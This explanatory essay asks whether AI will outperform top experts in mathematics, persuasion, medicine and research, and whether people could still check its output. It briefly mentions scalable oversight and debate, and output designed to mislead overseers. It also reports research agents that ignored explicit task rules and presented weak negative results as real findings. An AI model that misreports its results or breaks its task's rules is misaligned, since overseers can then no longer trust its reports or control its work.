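# Whether AI Could Replace the World's Best Experts, and Whether People Could Still Understand Its Output

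## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Most of the artificial intelligence (AI) systems now under discussion are large language models. These programs learn to predict the next piece of text by training on huge amounts of writing. Companies then train them further to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks alone. Some researchers and company leaders expect such systems to outperform the best human specialists within a few years. Some of them, along with writers outside the industry, add that people will then be unable to check or understand what the systems produce.

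Two claims are often made together, but either could be true without the other. The performance claim is that AI will outperform top experts within a few years. A top expert here is one of the few best people in a field, not a typical professional. The comprehension claim is that people will lose the ability to check and understand what AI produces.

A machine could beat every living mathematician and still write proofs that mathematicians can follow. Something like this happened in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's eighty-year-old conjecture on how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) reports that nine mathematicians published a companion paper the same day, verifying the argument and putting it into language their colleagues could use.

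The comprehension claim does not require a superhuman machine. In January 1968 Henry Kissinger, the future US secretary of state, warned the politician Nelson Rockefeller that a senior policymaker has more information than he can cope with in a crisis. Niall Ferguson, Kissinger's biographer, recalls the warning in his foreword to *Genesis* (2024), a book on AI by Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt. Ordinary government agencies had produced all of that information. A machine that was no cleverer than their staff but much faster would have made the policymaker's position worse.

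### Who makes the claim

The best-known statement of the performance claim comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats a definition of "powerful AI" he first gave in 2024. Such a system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It works through a computer as a remote employee would, can run laboratory equipment, and can spend hours, days or weeks on a task without supervision. It does all of this with more skill than the most capable people. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

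Under this definition, AI replaces an expert when it does the expert's whole job at least as well as the expert would, and without the expert's help. This requires much more than high test scores.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported Amodei's "strong belief" that the world will face such machines within a year or two, but his own wording is less definite. He sees "a decent chance" of powerful AI in one to two years and a very strong chance in the next few, and he allows that it could be considerably further out. He reasons that AI systems have improved steadily for a decade as companies added computing power and training tasks, and that if this continues, which he grants is uncertain, AI must soon be better than people at essentially everything.

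Amodei's definition does not settle the comprehension claim. His imagined AI asks for clarification "in the way a smart employee would", which suggests a manager who still knows what the work is for and can judge its quality. He lists five dangers of his country of geniuses: the machines' own intentions, misuse for destruction, misuse for seizing power, economic disruption and indirect effects. Output that nobody can check could contribute to several of these, but he does not list it as a separate danger.

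The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton also holds a version of the performance claim. "I think it's going to get much more intelligent than us — that's my guess," he told an audience, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. His example was mathematics, a closed system in which he said an AI can repeatedly propose conjectures, test them and learn from the failures. The argument works well for mathematics and for games such as Go. It works less well for medicine or engineering, where testing an idea often requires an experiment that takes time.

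Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has made a claim about breadth that is easy to confuse with Amodei's. According to Princeton University's *Eric Schmidt ’76 shares AI insights in McCosh 50 book launch conversation* (2024), he said at the Princeton launch of *Genesis* in November 2024 that AI systems were "testing at 80 or 90% of the graduate level knowledge in every field", and that no person could do the same in every field. A system with graduate knowledge of every subject knows more than any individual, but may still be worse at chemistry than the best chemists.

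The comprehension claim is more explicit in *Genesis* itself. In a passage that Ferguson quotes, *Genesis* says that AI can reach new and correct findings about the world by non-human methods, and that this unsettles both a five-century loyalty to the scientific method and humanity's belief that it alone understands reality. It asks, but does not predict, whether the result might be "a return to a premodern acceptance of unexplained authority", in words quoted by Publishers Weekly's review. This concern is separate from machine error, because it applies even when the findings are correct. People would accept them because an authority had provided them, which is also why they once accepted false ones.

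### Earlier versions

The idea is much older than present AI systems. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the British mathematician Irving John Good proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a human baby, then, for a little more money, one with that of the baby Newton. People would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then advance explosively, and "human scientists might have to take a back seat". Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978, but conceded that he might be wrong and that machines might turn out to be merely "fantastically useful" for retrieving information.

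Good also gave an early example of a machine proof that he thought was better than anything the programmers would have come up with. The program had to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal base angles. Call the triangle AOB, with OA equal to OB. The program compared it with its mirror image, BOA. OA equals OB, OB equals OA, and the angle at O is common to both, so the two triangles are congruent and the base angles are equal. A schoolchild can follow this proof, so a machine's output can be surprising and still be easy to understand.

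Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gave the idea its classic form, defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. This condition assumes that people could understand what the machine told them.

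Ted Chiang, a science fiction writer, dropped that assumption. *Catching crumbs from the table* (Chiang, 2000), published in *Nature*, is written as an editorial from a future in which no human has submitted original research for 25 years. The superior scientists are "metahumans", whose parents chose a gene therapy for them before birth. They exchange findings by a direct neural link that ordinary brains cannot use. Human journals print translations, which puzzle even the most brilliant human readers. Some human scientists have left the field. The others interpret metahuman work by deciphering papers, taking devices apart to work out the physics behind them, and observing laboratories from a distance.

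In Chiang's story, experiments have recently confirmed one scholar's interpretation of some metahuman genetics papers that were by then ten years old. Humans can therefore still come to understand some metahuman work, though years late, and can check some of their interpretations of it.

Machine-learning researchers took up the question as a practical problem between 2016 and 2018. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei and five co-authors, used the name "scalable oversight" for the problem of training a system when judging its work is so expensive that people can look closely at only a small share of it. *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Amodei, addressed tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. It proposed having two AI systems argue before a human judge. Scalable oversight has since come to mean methods that let people judge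 the work of systems that outperform them at the task.

### Producing, checking and understanding

The claim that people will be unable to "follow" AI is too vague to test, because "follow" could mean producing a result, checking it or understanding it. Checking a result means establishing that it is right. Understanding it means knowing why it is right, well enough to explain, contest and extend it.

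A person can check a sudoku answer without being able to produce or understand it. The solver starts with a nine-by-nine grid that has some digits printed and must fill in the rest so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. Solving a hard puzzle may take an hour. Checking the answer takes a minute or two and no skill at sudoku, because the checker only has to go through the 27 rows, columns and boxes and make sure that the printed digits are still in place. Someone who has only done this knows that the answer is right, but doesn't understand it well enough to say why a certain square had to hold a 7, show a friend where a failed attempt went wrong, or use the same reasoning on the next puzzle.

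Testing a drug is slower and less certain than checking a sudoku. Doctors can establish that a drug works without knowing why, by giving it to one randomly chosen group of patients and a placebo to another, then comparing the two. The trial may take years, its result is only probable, and it covers only the kinds of patient who took part. If no chemist or doctor can explain the effect, the drug is verified but not understood. That phrase describes human knowledge as a whole, so it does not apply when only the person checking a sudoku lacks understanding.

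Checking a bridge design is much harder to separate from understanding it. No fixed list of tests can establish whether a new bridge will stand. A second engineer has to decide which loads matter, redo the calculations and think of what the designer may have forgotten, all of which depends on knowing why bridges stand up. If engineers lost that knowledge, they would soon be unable to check designs.

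The comprehension claim therefore involves losing both understanding of the answers and assurance that they are right. In work where answers can be checked mechanically, people could lose understanding and keep that assurance, but they would lose both where checking relies on an expert's judgement.

The Hannah Arendt Center (2023) quotes an essay in which Kissinger, Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher say that knowledge and understanding advanced together in Enlightenment science, as researchers explained what had been mysterious. They say AI separates the two. Park writes, "A proof is a product. Understanding is a capacity." The capacity to interpret a proof, test it and build on it exists only in people who have spent years in training, so a country that stops training them loses that capacity even if it keeps every proof.

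### Output and inner workings

"Nobody understands AI" can also mean that nobody knows how the systems work inside. That is largely true, but it is a different subject. Good noticed the phenomenon in 1959, when he suggested that people would tend to speak of a machine's "judgement" once it made a decision whose logic its designers and programmers did not fully understand.

eWeek's *Godfather of AI Proposes Maternal Programming Amid Dire Warnings for Humanity* quotes Hinton as saying that he would not be surprised if AI systems developed their own language for thinking, "and we have no idea what they're thinking". This remark concerns the machine's thoughts rather than its output, so it does not support the comprehension claim. A system that reasoned in a private language could still produce a bridge design in ordinary drawings that engineers could check.

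An experiment that Park describes shows the difference between understanding an output and understanding how it was produced. Researchers trained a small neural network on modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Anyone who can tell the time can check and understand that output. When the researchers examined the network's internal workings, they found that it had turned addition into rotation around a circle instead of memorising the answers. It did this with Fourier transforms, a technique for breaking patterns into waves, which nobody had taught it. The researchers could recognise the method only because they already knew Fourier transforms.

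People can also understand a machine without understanding its output. A programmer may understand every line of a short search program but be unable to make sense of the billion-line result it prints. Knowing more about a machine's inner workings might well help people judge its output, especially if the output is designed to mislead them. The subject here, though, is the output itself, such as a proof, drug, design or piece of software that people have to accept or reject.

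### Too much to read, or too deep to grasp

Two different obstacles could keep people from taking in that output, and the first is its quantity. By Amodei's figures, a million copies of a system working at ten times human speed would do the work of ten million experts. If each expert wrote one page a day, people would face ten million new pages daily, and most would go unread even if every page were easy to understand.

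The other obstacle is depth. The best human specialists might study a single page for as long as they wanted, have every question answered, and still not understand why it was right. Chiang's story includes both obstacles, since the metahumans publish terabytes of work and even the cleverest people alive can't understand the translations.

A rough way to tell a problem of quantity from a problem of depth is to imagine stopping the machines for a century. People would catch up if the problem was quantity, and in the meantime more readers, better sorting or a slower pace would all help, but if the problem was depth, they would understand no more after a hundred years of reading. Real cases would seldom be so clear. Suppose an AI system produced a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about how the prime numbers are distributed. A formal proof is written in a language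 so exact that a computer can check every step. If computers had checked the proof but no person had read it through, that alone wouldn't show whether the problem was quantity or depth.

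## How AI systems compare with the best human experts

Researchers compare AI systems with human experts in four ways. They set exam questions, ask experts to grade finished work without telling them who made it, give the systems problems that no person has solved, or run contests and trials against particular people. The meaning of a result depends on the method and on which experts took part.

Every system can take the same exam, and a program can mark it cheaply because the answers are known. But an exam covers only questions that someone can already answer, and a system with a high mark may do badly at a closely related skill. According to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, a system with near-perfect marks on multiple-choice medical questions may still do badly when tested on how it revises a judgement after receiving new, conflicting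 facts about a patient.

Blind grading suits work that has no single right answer, such as a treatment plan or a research paper, but graders can be inconsistent. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. It adds that a developer can submit many machine-written papers and announce only the acceptances.

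An AI system that solves an unsolved problem has no answer to copy, and it has done what everyone who tried the problem failed to do. Epoch AI, which produces the *FrontierMath* series of mathematics tests, has pointed out that such results are still hard to interpret, because the problem may be unimportant or people may never have tried very hard to solve it.

Contests are the most direct comparison, as when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Each result reflects the particular opponents and rules. The opponents are often ordinary professionals rather than top experts, and a rule such as a ban on looking things up can affect the result as much as ability does.

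### Mathematics

The case that AI has overtaken top experts is strongest in mathematics, at least for solving problems that someone else has stated. In mid-2024, AI systems still had difficulty with secondary-school mathematics. By the end of 2025, they were solving problems designed so that only top human experts could solve them, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress.

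Tier 4 is the hardest level of the institute's FrontierMath exam. When it appeared in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best system scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, according to the technology outlet QbitAI. The question sets differ, but corrections alone could not explain most of the gain.

AI systems have also solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. OpenAI disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May 2026, and more such results followed in July, as the technology writer Alberto (2026) recounts. On 10 July GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a publicly available model, returned a proof of the fifty-year-old cycle double cover conjecture about an hour after receiving the request. The conjecture is that in any network that stays connected when any one link is cut, one can choose a set of loops so that each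 link lies on exactly two of them. Ten days later an Anthropic researcher announced that the company's Fable model had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about equations. The mathematician Terence Tao thought it highly unlikely that the model had found its counterexample by brute force.

On 1 August OpenAI published ten more results from an internal version of Astra. The company estimated that finding the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in computing at its public prices. Quanta Magazine reported that Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of the problems Erdős posed, said AI models were "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".

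OpenAI released the ten results with formal proofs in Lean, a programming language with its own proof checker. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that mathematicians still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the original problem and decide whether the result mattered, and that none of the ten had been peer reviewed. Caution was reasonable because an OpenAI executive had claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, when it had found solutions already in the published literature.

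OpenAI also did not give Astra's failure rate. Noam Brown, a researcher there, acknowledged that Astra had tried other major problems without success, but eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how many, or how much people had helped. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes AI's successes on open problems as an existence proof. One success is enough to show that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics, but not how often it can do so.

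A test published a month later, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), also counted failures. It uses 68 of the 652 Erdős problems that were open in August, selected for difficulty and mathematical interest. To solve a problem, a system must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. Epoch AI (2026) allows each system one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. Of the first five systems tested, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%).

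Astra got almost everything right on one test but scored only 3% on the other, a list of 68 problems. Every human expert who had tried those problems before the list was drawn up had failed, so Astra's low score doesn't show that mathematicians are ahead. By about the end of October, Epoch AI listed 17 of the problems as solved, including some solved without AI.

These results don't cover everything a top mathematician does. Alberto reports that Brown said in August that Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures". The machine-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared later, in November, but a person had posed that conjecture.

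### Persuasion

Researchers have also tested AI against some of the world's best debaters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The paper is a preprint, released before peer review, and comes mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

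In the first experiment, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages, typically for 14 minutes, with a person or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The experiment measured persuasion by how far participants' own ratings moved compared with the control group's, rather than by having anyone grade the arguments.

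The human persuaders included 132 ordinary people, 87 of the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Ordinary people moved opinion by 4.7 points, the tournament's best by 7.2 and the debaters by 8.3. The AI systems beat the debaters by 4.6 points. In the first two experiments, none of the 275 people had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

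Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI, see which of their conversations had worked and read what the AI would have written in their place. The debaters improved by one point, which could have been due to chance.

Slowing the AI down worked much better. In the first experiment, it wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. In this experiment, then, the AI beat top experts because it could supply more information, faster. That advantage still matters in practice, because nobody using such a system to win votes has a reason to slow it down.

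In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, were typical professionals in the sense used here, unlike the debaters. Both canvassers and debaters usually speak to people rather than type to them, so the text format may have favoured the AI.

### Medicine

In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that AI working alone may soon provide better care than doctors, whether or not those doctors use AI. As Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports, they hold that language models already surpass physicians at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing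 some chronic diseases. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for real use in "some, maybe many" kinds of medical work by 2030. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai Health and OpenAI.

The essay interprets existing studies rather than reporting a new trial, so it has no single comparison group of doctors. One of its figures comes from Microsoft's Diagnostic Orchestrator, which makes a language model act as a panel of physicians. The system starts with a short description of a difficult published case and must request and pay for each further finding or test. It reached the right diagnosis in 79.9% of cases at an average cost of $2,397, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's MAI-DxO boosts AI diagnostic accuracy and cuts costs*. A group of 21 experienced American and British physicians was right in 19.9% of cases at an average cost of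 $2,963.

Those physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. They were also generalists, as International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reported in October, after the study had passed peer review. A generalist with a baffling patient would normally look things up and call a specialist. The study shows that the system is far better than a generalist who can do neither, but it provides little evidence of how the system would compare with a specialist.

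Most of the other evidence also concerns generalists. The table gives the main result from each of eight comparisons collected in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*.

| Task | Doctors compared | Doctors' score | AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning, six written cases | 50 in internal medicine, emergency medicine and primary care | 74% | 92% |
| Treatment decisions, five written cases | 92 in the same three fields | 35.7% | 43.7% |
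| Right diagnosis among ten guesses, 302 difficult published cases | 20 in internal medicine | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Right first diagnosis, 159 text consultations with actors | 20 in primary care | 66% | 78% |
| Right diagnosis among three guesses, consultations with images and documents | 19 in primary care | 68% | 80% |
| Appropriate plan at the first of several visits, 100 scenarios | 21 in primary care | 72% | 95% |
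| Exact or near diagnosis on arrival, 76 real emergency cases | Two attending physicians (better score shown) | 55.3% | 67.1% |
| Diagnosis from hospital records, 311 emergency cases | Four experienced specialists | 78.1% | 87.8% |

The emergency study in the seventh row is one of the more realistic, because the AI received the same raw text from patients' records that the doctors saw, and the graders did not know which diagnoses were the AI's. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* gives the second doctor's score as 50%. According to Mondo's *AI "isprašio" ljekare u postavljanju dijagnoza?*, critics objected that both doctors were internists rather than emergency physicians. They added that an emergency doctor's main task is to spot anything that could kill the patient immediately, and that identifying the disease can wait.

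The study in the last row comes closest to a test against specialists. It used MIRA, a German system that takes histories, orders tests and writes treatment plans inside a simulated hospital. According to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, the cases covered eight kinds of disease and came from a public dataset that may have been part of the AI models' training data. The doctors also worked in the German emergency system, which differs from those of other countries. The study's four experienced specialists are a stronger comparison group than twenty general practitioners, but none of the eight studies recruited doctors for being the best diagnosticians in their specialty, so the evidence so far is about typical professionals.

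Graders may also reward qualities that raise scores more than they help patients. Two of the studies appeared in *Nature*, one of MIRA and the other of Google's AMIE system (the comparison over several visits in the sixth row). Julie Jacko, a professor of health informatics at the University of Edinburgh, said that many of the advantages they reported lay in the "precision and completeness of plans" more than in clinical correctness. But both studies used language models that newer ones have since surpassed, so their results could understate what AI can do now.

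The American Medical Association (AMA) rejected the essay's conclusion. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said that "simply performing a diagnostic test" is not the practice of medicine (Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*). A framework the AMA issued that week gives doctors lasting responsibility for human connection, clinical judgement and the proper use of technology. The framework defines a doctor's job more broadly than the studies do, but it doesn't contradict their scores.

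Whyte also disputed the evidence, according to Landymore (2026) in *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper*. He said that some of the studies were simulations rather than blinded experiments, and that others contradicted the essay, including one that found most patients had trouble getting the expertise they needed from a chatbot. The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated consultations, and that a few recent studies found doctors equal to or better than AI.

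The dispute over simulations is about whether AI can get the facts from a patient or needs someone to supply them. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes an exchange on this point between Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, and Emanuel and Baker-Butler, who helped write the essay. Wachter accepts that AI will often beat doctors when given a curated set of facts. He had cited an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less well when laypeople described the case to it than when it read a clinical summary. Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied that those laypeople were passing on someone else's symptoms. One of them had read that a patient had the worst headache of their life but told the AI about a "bad headache".

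The two authors also cited a study of 461 real visits. An AI interviewed each patient by online chat and recommended treatment. A doctor, who could read the AI's recommendation, then saw the patient. By the authors' account, the doctors' own recommendations were still worse than the AI's. This study answers the objection about curated facts better than any study with actors, although the doctors were again ordinary practitioners. Wachter now agrees that AI will eventually learn to make sense of a messy real case, but he still thinks the authors undervalue what doctors do besides choosing diagnoses and treatments.

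The paper's most controversial claim is that a doctor who checks a superior AI will make its results worse. It cites an analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical, in which adding a person lowered performance when the AI alone was better than people alone. The first three studies in the table also tested doctors with AI help, who scored 76%, 43.0% and 51.7%, while the AI alone scored 92%, 43.7% and 59.1%. The difference in the second study was only 0.7 percentage points, and in all three the doctors did better with AI than without it. The loss seems to depend on the task, and averages like these do not show whether the doctors were catching the AI's rarest and most dangerous mistakes. Dangerous mistakes did occur in a separate test of 31 language models on 100 real cases in which a family doctor had consulted a specialist, with a potential for severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases.

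### Research projects

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI could carry out a whole research project, from an open question to a finished paper. They obtained two papers on AI that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. They gave an AI agent, a system that works through many steps by itself, each paper's central question but not the paper. The agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the AI model, further credit for experiments and full access to the web. The original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the result as they would a conference submission.

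The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model, did all the engineering without human help. Both papers failed clearly, with overall marks of two and one out of six. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions much like those the authors had taken. But they tested their ideas on small datasets, some handpicked and some artificial, then presented weak negative results as real findings. In both cases, they gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They spent less than half of the $3,000.

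These were only two projects. The graders knew a machine had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the failures are probably not specific to one model. Newer models may do better, and the group plans to test some of them.

Machine-written papers have done better with conference reviewers. In 2025, one of three papers by an earlier system, AI Scientist-v2, scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop. The reviewers did not know which papers a machine had written, but they had far less time and knew far less about the question than the graders Kirgis and colleagues recruited. The human work in the shadowed projects also set a high standard, because it came from specialists aiming for a leading conference.

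In other parts of AI research, agents have already beaten human experts. Kirgis and colleagues list several examples, including making a small language model train faster and using a weaker model to train a stronger one. In each case, the agent could try thousands of variations, and a program measured whether each was an improvement. AI's lead over top experts is clearest on tasks of this kind and in mathematics, where Lean can check proofs. This may be partly because a lead is easier to prove when a program measures the results. But the agents in the two NeurIPS projects did struggle without such a program. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and the drafts were never accepted. The reviews identified many of the faults that the human graders later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats.

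## Whether outscoring experts means replacing them, and how soon

The agents in those two NeurIPS projects had an advantage over a working scientist, because someone had already given them a question worth months of work. Choosing such questions and noticing when a question is wrong are both large parts of an expert's job. A surgeon asked to treat a painful knee, for example, may find that the problem is in the hip. Experts also have to keep a project going for months or years while its goals change and its budget shrinks. When it is finished, one of them signs the drawings or the prescription and is responsible for the results.

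High scores on set questions are weak evidence of these abilities. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls today's models "jagged" because they reach expert level on many hard tasks and fail at others that most people find simple. Strong answers make up for weak ones in an exam, but one missing skill can ruin a whole project in a job. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how long the paper could be. Both papers would have broken the conference's submission rules even if the science had been good.

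Responsibility for the result is partly a legal matter. A licensing board can discipline a surgeon, and a court can make an engineering firm pay. A company could accept the same liability for its AI system. If no company does, the law may keep experts in their jobs even when they no longer improve the work.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, tries to measure how much work a model can do alone. Its researchers record how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software. They then give a model the same tasks and fit a curve showing how its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working hours, at which it succeeds half the time. The model may need far less time than a person to do the same task.

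Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR put the horizon at 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The second estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks.

The horizon is much shorter at 80% success than at 50%. For Claude Opus 4.5, it is 27 minutes at 80% and 4 hours 49 minutes at 50%, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR uses a logistic curve, in which each halving of the task length multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, and these two figures imply a factor of about 1.5. If the curve kept its shape, the model would reach 95% success only on tasks of about two minutes or less. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing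 critic of language models, objects that METR has no data at 95% or 99%. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he adds that a software engineer's real job may involve overseeing projects that last months or years.

Small differences in reliability become large ones over a long project. Suppose a project has ten steps, each depending on the one before. A system that gets each step right 80% of the time completes all ten about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes all ten about 90% of the time.

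This calculation assumes that nobody repairs a failed step. If a check caught every failure and the system had one more independent try at each failed step, its success rate per step would rise from 80% to 96%, and it would finish about two projects in three. Programmers can often build such checks, and Lean provides them for formal proofs.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points to differences that METR acknowledges: a program can score every task, none involves interacting with other agents, and few penalise mistakes or require the model to conserve resources.

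The technology writer Ramez Naam has used company records to estimate how much this matters. On METR's chart, the best model of early 2026 had an 80% horizon of about 4 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Part of the gap arises because METR timed generally skilled programmers, and a specialist in the same code might be up to ten times faster. But Naam calculates that the horizons people now infer from benchmarks are 33 to 41 times longer than those in the company data, so this can't explain all of it. Staff may also give harder work to better models, which would hold the success rate down as the models improved.

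Single runs can go far beyond these averages. One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots* reports an Epoch AI finding that Claude Opus 4.7, working alone for 14 hours at a cost of $251, built a software package that would take people 2 to 17 weeks. This shows what a model can do with a well-defined job, but it is little evidence of how often the model would succeed.

In November, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Press accounts describe mixed results. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the newest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. But Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on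 Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that METR staff judged none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### What AI companies report about their own research

AI companies have the most detailed records of AI doing expert work, because they use it to build their next models. Anthropic says that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The company rated its work on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, Mint explained in *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude counts as leading when it can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. It did none of the measured work with full autonomy, which is the standard for replacement used here.

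Anthropic made the measurement itself, largely with its own model, Claude. It drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, had Claude investigate how people and AI did them, and had a separate Claude model assign the levels, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report.

OpenAI's figures are also self-reported, and it too used an AI system to judge success. In September, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. A November follow-up with the same title reported that by October agents were completing 35% of tasks of that length on their own, up from 13% in March. The rate was 79% when agents monitored a training run, but only 25% when they wrote code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI cautions that researchers may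 have changed which tasks they delegate, so some of the improvement may not come from better models.

AI agents' work may still need an expert even when it looks finished. OpenAI's researchers told the company that such work can contain mistakes that take a person substantial effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. They also said that people came up with every core idea they named behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some described developing ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights, as Infobae reported in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). Another had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

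The nearest thing to an outside check comes from METR, whose researchers had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff for 11 weeks. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Most of AI's contribution came from its work as an assistant. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

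Anthropic's employees gave a far higher number, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated their answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Even if the employees were right, the company as a whole might speed up much less. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole would take about half as long. The unchanged work, which at OpenAI includes deciding which ideas to pursue, would then limit how fast the company could work.

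### Whether an expert still adds anything

If AI does part of a job better than the expert, the expert may still be worth keeping as a partner. Chess has the longest record of such partnerships. The year after he lost to Deep Blue, Kasparov played a match in Spain in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005, two American amateurs running several chess programs won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, against a field that included grandmasters with computers. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the machine mattered more than strength at chess. But the programs kept improving, and a grandmaster who overrules one today will usually choose a worse move.

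People therefore kept contributing for years after the best of them had lost to computers, but not indefinitely. Professional chess survived because audiences like to watch people play, a reason that rarely applies to work such as accounting. Chess also has fixed rules and an undisputed result, so partnerships between people and AI may last longer in work where someone has to decide what counts as success.

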